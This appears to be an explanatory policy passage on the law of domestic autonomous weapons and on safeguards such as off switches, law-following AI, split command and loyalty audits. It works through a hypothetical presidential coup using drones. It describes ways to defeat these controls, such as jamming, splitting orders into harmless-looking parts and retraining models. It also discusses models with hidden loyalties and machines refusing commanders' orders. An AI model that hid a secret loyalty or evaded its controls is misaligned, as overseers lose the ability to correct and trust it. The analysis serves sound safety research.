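The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures applies whoever flew the drone. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to think the person is seriously dangerous. It would probably not help the government to argue that no officer decided to shoot the woman. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Court treated a driver's fatal crash into a police roadblock as a seizure because police had stopped him by means they had intentionally put in place.

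It is harder to predict how a court would judge whether the shot was reasonable. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), judges ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, but here no officer made a decision on the scene. Judges might instead ask whether it was reasonable to launch a drone with that target profile over that crowd. The answer should be no, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

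A 2018 federal law also forbids flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes it. It is uncertain how far the law applies to military and other government aircraft. The president appoints the official who can grant exceptions. The remaining rules depend on who operates the drone.

| Operator | Posse Comitatus Act | Pentagon directive | Whom the woman's family could sue |
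|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Applies, unless an exception such as the Insurrection Act does | Applies | The United States, with large exceptions |
| National Guard under a governor | Does not apply | Does not govern the governor's decision | Guard members and officials personally |
| Federal police agency | Does not apply | Does not apply | The United States, but hardly ever the officers |
| City police | Does not apply | Does not apply | The officers and the city |

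The army faces the most obstacles. Without the Insurrection Act or another exception, the flight would probably be a crime, since Breyer counted even crowd control as executing the laws. If the president invoked the act, he would first have to order the crowd to disperse. The senior officials would still have to approve the drone, because its targets are people. In 2015 the Pentagon limited armed drones inside the country to training, exercises and tests, but a defence secretary can rewrite that policy without asking Congress. Trump's memorandum on AI requires respect for civil liberties, but it expressly gives nobody a right to enforce that requirement in court.

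State law mainly governs the National Guard when it is under a governor's command. A drone supplied by the army might have passed the Pentagon's review, but the governor decides whether to fly it. The aftermath of the Kent State shootings suggests how slowly the courts might respond. In 1970, Ohio Guard troops killed four students at a protest. No guardsman was convicted. The Supreme Court let the families sue the governor and Guard officers in 1974, and the families settled for $675,000 in 1979.

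A federal police agency is subject to fewer outside limits than the army. The Department of Homeland Security flew unarmed Predator drones over the Los Angeles protests in 2025. Both it and the Justice Department allow deadly force only against someone who seems to pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but each department writes its own policy. The family of someone killed by such an agency would also struggle to sue the people responsible. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let a man sue a Border Patrol agent for excessive force and made clear that it would rarely allow such suits. The family could instead seek damages from the United States, but that would not punish anyone.

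City police answer to state law, their own council and a federal law that lets people sue local officials. Officers often escape liability through qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier cases have clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. That defence is easier to use when the weapon is new. But a city has no such immunity when its official policy causes harm, and a target profile that senior police approved in advance looks much more like a policy than one officer's split-second mistake does. Autonomous weapons could therefore make it easier to hold a city responsible, while making it harder to blame anyone who works for it.

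A few states have banned police drones that carry lethal weapons. Illinois forbids police to put any weapon on a drone. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones, such as tear gas. California leaves the decision to elected officials, as in the San Francisco dispute over robots. In states without such laws, nothing would specifically prohibit a police department with the FAA's permission from letting a drone choose whom to shoot, though the general rules on deadly force would apply. The drone laws also apply only to aircraft, so they would not cover a robot on wheels with the same gun and software.

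## Ways to keep automated forces answerable to the law

Most laws that limit the use of force at home work only if somebody refuses an order or a court acts in time. Several proposals would instead build limits into the weapons, or into how governments command, buy and staff them.

Suppose a president has declared an emergency, and the legislature will meet at 11 p.m. to end it. At 9 p.m. he orders the army's machines to surround the building and keep the members out. The army has 2,000 small armed drones, some wheeled robots and a planning system, which is a large AI model that turns orders into tasks for each machine. The president wants to stop the vote, but he says terrorists are about to attack and nobody may enter before morning.

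### A ban on domestic use

Forethought tentatively suggests adding exceptions to Amodei's domestic ban. Fully autonomous weapons could operate inside the country against foreign invaders or other AI systems, but only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection by people.

If a ban on using autonomous drones inside the country exists only in a statute, the drones can still fly there, and an order to use them fails only if an officer refuses to pass it on. Engineers could also build the ban into the weapons, with a lock that keeps them from arming inside the country. The order would then fail before any drone took off, unless someone had already removed the lock in a software update.

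The president could also try to get around the ban's wording by calling the terrorists foreign invaders, or by having one loyal officer approve every shot so that the weapons no longer counted as fully autonomous. He might not even need weapons, since unarmed robots parked across the doors would keep most members out. A ban that covered all this would also forbid some reasonable uses, such as robots that guard the building on an ordinary day. Still, it would be easy to apply, because an officer can recognize an armed drone over the capital without consulting a lawyer.

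### An off switch outside the president's control

Amodei suggests that a legal review panel or the courts could hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. Forethought wants such a switch to be hard-coded, so that it works regardless of what the weapon's neural network has learned. Otherwise, a model trained to refuse unlawful orders might treat the shutdown signal as unlawful and refuse it.

In the example, the drones would reach the building first. A member stopped at the gate would call the panel, and if enough panel members answered and agreed, the drones would land, perhaps in time for the vote. If the switch works by sending a stop signal, the president can defeat it by jamming the signal or detaining the panel. The panel could instead issue a permit that lasts 30 minutes, and the weapons would shut down unless the panel renewed it. Jamming would then ground the drones. To keep them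 flying, the president would have to force the panel to renew the permit, or have engineers remove the permit check from the software beforehand.

The panel could also abuse the switch. A general who won over its members might persuade them to ground the machines that protect an elected government, then attack with ordinary soldiers.

### AI trained to refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should serve their users only within the law. They define an agent as software that does computer-based work as well as a human expert, which could include operating military drones. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", because it obeys the law only when breaking it might get its user into trouble. Their proposal extends to AI a rule that already applies to people.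 As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the law assumes that employees and other human agents keep their own duty to obey it, whatever their employer wants.

O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate laws into computer code, because leading models can already reason about written laws with some reliability. Earlier scholars often assumed this translation would be necessary, though it is hard to do for a term like "excessive" harm.

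O'Keefe and colleagues also doubt that lawsuits would be enough. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, but if an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state may be immune. They therefore want governments to test AI agents before using them in such roles, and to reject any that do not follow the law reliably enough.

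In the legislature example, the refusal would have to come from the planning system, because the small recognition program on a drone cannot distinguish a senator from anyone else in a suit. A planning system given the whole order might guard the building but refuse to keep members out, which would stop the order within seconds. But the president's staff could split the order into harmless-looking parts by telling the system to admit only people on a list and having a clerk leave the members off it. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions and proposes that people review the logs afterwards, but that would be too late for a vote at 11 p.m.

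A government could still have the model retrained or replaced. The supply-chain ruling against Anthropic also gives developers a reason not to train models to refuse orders. To make retraining harder, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could require the government's AI agents to run only on chips that reject uncertified models.

### Command split among several people

Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. In one design, junior officers each command a small group of weapons, and a general can direct a large force only through them. In another, a large group of weapons can act together only after several people approve the order. Bigger changes to the weapons' objectives would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto.

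How small the groups must be depends on what a coup requires, not on the size of the army. To post one drone every ten metres around a building with an 800-metre perimeter, the president needs 80 drones in the air, or 320 in total at the earlier rate of four drones for each one flying. If each officer commands 50, he needs seven officers, and he can pick the seven most loyal of the army's 40. A rule that only certain officers' drones may fly in the capital would take away this choice. If the order also needed approval from the legislature's own security chief, that chief would probably block it.

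Within a few weeks, the president could transfer the officers and appoint others. An American president could also argue that Congress cannot give anyone else a veto over the commander-in-chief's orders, and it is uncertain how the courts would rule.

### Several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers mainly protects against secret loyalties. If one company had corrupted its drones, the others' drones would still work as intended. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all use one developer's AI to design their weapons, since that developer could then corrupt all the weapons. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that one company's model could control a robot while another company's model could shut it down.

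A second model can also catch accidental mistakes, but it increases the number of lawful orders refused. Suppose each model obeys one unlawful order in ten and wrongly refuses one lawful order in a hundred, and their errors are independent. If either can stop the weapon, the pair obeys only one unlawful order in a hundred, but it wrongly refuses about two lawful orders in a hundred. Models trained on much the same text would probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

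None of this stops the president's order if every supplier has trained its model to obey him. He could also drop any supplier that has not done so.

### Audits for secret loyalty

Forethought proposes giving independent auditors access to the model, its training data and code, the history of changes to the code, and other relevant records. Such access seems to help. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that had been given a hidden objective. Only the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. But Davidson points out that such experiments have rarely included an adversary trying to hide a model's loyalty from the auditors.

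The army must also use the same model that the auditors examined. Developers can compute a fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the weights. They can give this fingerprint to several outsiders, who later check the deployed model against it. Davidson also suggests depositing a copy of the weights so that auditors can test it years later with better methods.

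An audit offers no protection against machines that openly obey the president. The fingerprint might still help in the example by revealing beforehand that somebody had retrained a law-following model. A president who chose the auditors could weaken both checks.

### People in key posts

Governments could also keep people in posts where they can stop an order. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that human officials may fear prosecution for breaking the law, while a machine would not. For example, one officer might have to release the drones from their boxes and another might have to connect them to the network. Either officer could then stop the order by refusing it, or by asking for it in writing and waiting until the vote was over.

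Requiring human approval for orders to autonomous weapons works only if the weapons cannot act without it and the president cannot quickly replace the people who give it. A legislature could give these people fixed terms and forbid their dismissal without good reason. But after years of approving lawful orders, they may come to seem like an unnecessary delay for the army.

Governments could go further and bar AI agents from sensitive work. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical, because citizens would lose some of the benefits of better administration and officials may need trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones.

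### Who decides what is lawful

Suppose that at 9:30 p.m. the attorney general declares that the president may close the building in an emergency, and a judge orders the soldiers to open it. The developer's published rules prohibit its model from ever helping to obstruct a legislature, so the planning system can't follow all three.

American presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require machines to reject such an interpretation. If the machines must accept the president's reading, requiring them to follow the law offers no protection against an executive coup.

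The courts are a better choice, and O'Keefe and colleagues consider having AI predict how a court would rule. The AI could do this at 9 p.m., before any judge had heard the case. The prediction would have to exclude the effect of bribes and threats, or the president could make the closure count as lawful by frightening the judges. Davidson proposes that the AI assume judges are acting reasonably, so that it would not follow a supreme court that had joined the plot.

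However, many legal limits on the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court, so there may be little basis for predicting how a court would rule. If one judge could change how every machine interpreted the law, an eccentric ruling could paralyse the army. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first.

The developer has the weakest claim to decide what a model should do when the president and the courts disagree, since nobody elected it. It still has some influence, because it has to train the model to do something in that situation. Forethought warns against training a model to follow whatever the people who wrote its rules meant, since they might have had intentions that nobody else could find in the text. Leaving the question to the model's own legal reasoning is also risky, because the model might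 act on a reading that hardly any lawyer would accept.

It may be better for a legislature to settle a few cases in advance by publishing a short list of things that no machine may do on anybody's orders, such as keeping elected members out of their chamber. The machines would then not have to judge whether an emergency was genuine in those cases. Testers could try the model on a very large number of unusual cases, as Forethought recommends. The machines could respond to other disputed orders by doing nothing until a court ruled, but doing nothing is not always neutral. If the president ordered the machines to block the chamber's doors, doing nothing would let the members in. If the president's human guards were already blocking the doors and the legislature asked the machines for help, doing nothing would let the president win.

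Existing laws may also be poorly suited to machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to AI, and that acts that are harmless when a person does them may be harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, 80 drones hovering outside a legislature could blockade it, even though a single drone hovering there may break no law.

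Following the law does not protect people from bad laws either. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer legal rules to a developer's moral ones partly because democracies make laws by a legitimate process, but that reason does not apply to a dictator's laws. AXRP's interviewer observed that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and Davidson agreed that machines bound to the law might lock in too much.

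### Whether a machine should be able to refuse

A machine that can refuse its commander's orders may overrule an elected official. It may be wrong about the law, and if the whole army uses one model, every machine may make the same mistake at once. A developer could also hide a secret loyalty in a model by training it to raise legal objections only to orders that hurt the developer.

The danger of a machine refusing an order depends on what it does next. If it stops and reports why, the commander loses its help but can still send soldiers. If it attacks those soldiers, it has become an independent armed force. O'Keefe and colleagues ask only for refusal. Amodei suggests that weapons could also learn to seek out legitimate oversight, and Forethought wants AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. In the example, an alert could reach the members before they left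 home. But an enemy might exploit the alert channel, and a machine takes a side when it decides which authority is legitimate.

The safest design would probably let the machine refuse an order and notify a fixed list of people, but take no other action in response. It could use the standard that military law applies to soldiers, who must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but not every order they doubt. The machine would then wrongly refuse fewer lawful orders than if it refused whenever it had doubts, but a president with a clever legal opinion might get it to obey an unlawful one.

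### What the safeguards could cost in a war

Commanders can object that an enemy who stole the codes for an off switch could disable their army at the start of a war. Dividing the codes helps somewhat. Suppose nine judges each hold a key and any *k* of them can stop the weapons. An enemy has to steal *k* keys, and a president who wants to block the switch has to silence 10 − *k* judges. If *k* is three, the enemy needs three keys and the president has to silence seven judges. If *k* is seven, the numbers are reversed. The two numbers always add up to ten, so making both attacks harder requires adding keyholders, and a larger group would take longer to reach at night.

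Amodei does not explain how to protect the switch from an enemy. Forethought's closest answer is to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in military systems before others can exploit them. Governments could also limit the switch to weapons inside the country. An enemy who stole the code then couldn't stop drones fighting abroad, but could still stop those defending the capital against an invasion.

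A wrongful refusal could also lose a battle, for instance if a machine mistook an enemy headquarters for a hospital and would not fire. O'Keefe and colleagues do not discuss this case in detail, but they accept that foreign competition may push governments to adopt AI quickly. They say the most significant objection to their proposal may be that testing agents first would slow adoption and weaken the state. They are optimistic that good design can limit these effects, but say the work remains to be done.

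The objection that machines may wrongly refuse to act is much stronger for war abroad than for use at home. Soldiers may die if a drone wrongly refuses to act at the front, whereas the same mistake at a protest usually delays the police. An army could therefore set its machines to refuse more readily at home than abroad.

### Removing the safeguards first

A leader bent on seizing power can weaken the safeguards before giving the order. He could persuade the legislature to repeal the ban, fill the review panel with friends, replace the officers and procure a model without the refusals. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards but gives several reasons to build them anyway.

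One safeguard is that a government cannot change its contract with a developer without the developer's consent. This offers little protection when the government can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

Forethought is more convincing about opportunists. A leader who would never spend a year planning a coup might still send drones to the legislature on the night he was about to lose office if he knew they would obey, but a safeguard that takes three weeks to remove would stop him.

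Removing a safeguard can also warn people. Legislators and officers can all see what a president is doing if he has to repeal a law and dismiss judges, and this creates the common knowledge that matters in Singh's account of coups. But if one engineer can quietly remove a safeguard through a software update, people get no warning unless outsiders are checking the model's fingerprint.

A leader can disguise the purpose of even a public change, for example by claiming that the safeguards slow the army down in a war. Forethought therefore recommends safeguards with few drawbacks, because removing them is harder to justify. It also argues that leaders who do not know who will be able to seize power should want safeguards against anyone doing so. That argument may persuade a president who expects to leave office, but it is unlikely to persuade one who intends to stay.

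### What governments and developers have adopted

Few of these measures were in force by late 2026. No national legislature is known to have banned the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, although a few American states restrict armed police drones. No court or independent panel is known to hold an off switch, and no government is known to require audits for secret loyalty or to limit how many autonomous weapons one person may command.

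Congress was considering some weaker measures. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate committee's defence bill would require that operators be able to stop a weapon. However, those operators would answer to the same chain of command as whoever launched it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for robust safeguards in the final law.

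The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 in June. In July, a motion to move toward debate in the full Senate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. In early December, Congress was still negotiating the final version, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

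The Pentagon uses several AI vendors to avoid depending on a single company, not to prevent coups. No public information suggests that it uses one company's model to shut down another's.

Law-following AI is still mostly a research topic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a three-day meeting of more than forty scholars and is not meant as a statement of consensus. But O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading developers already instruct their agents to follow the law. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution does not cover some of Anthropic's specialized models, and the company can rewrite it without anyone else's consent.
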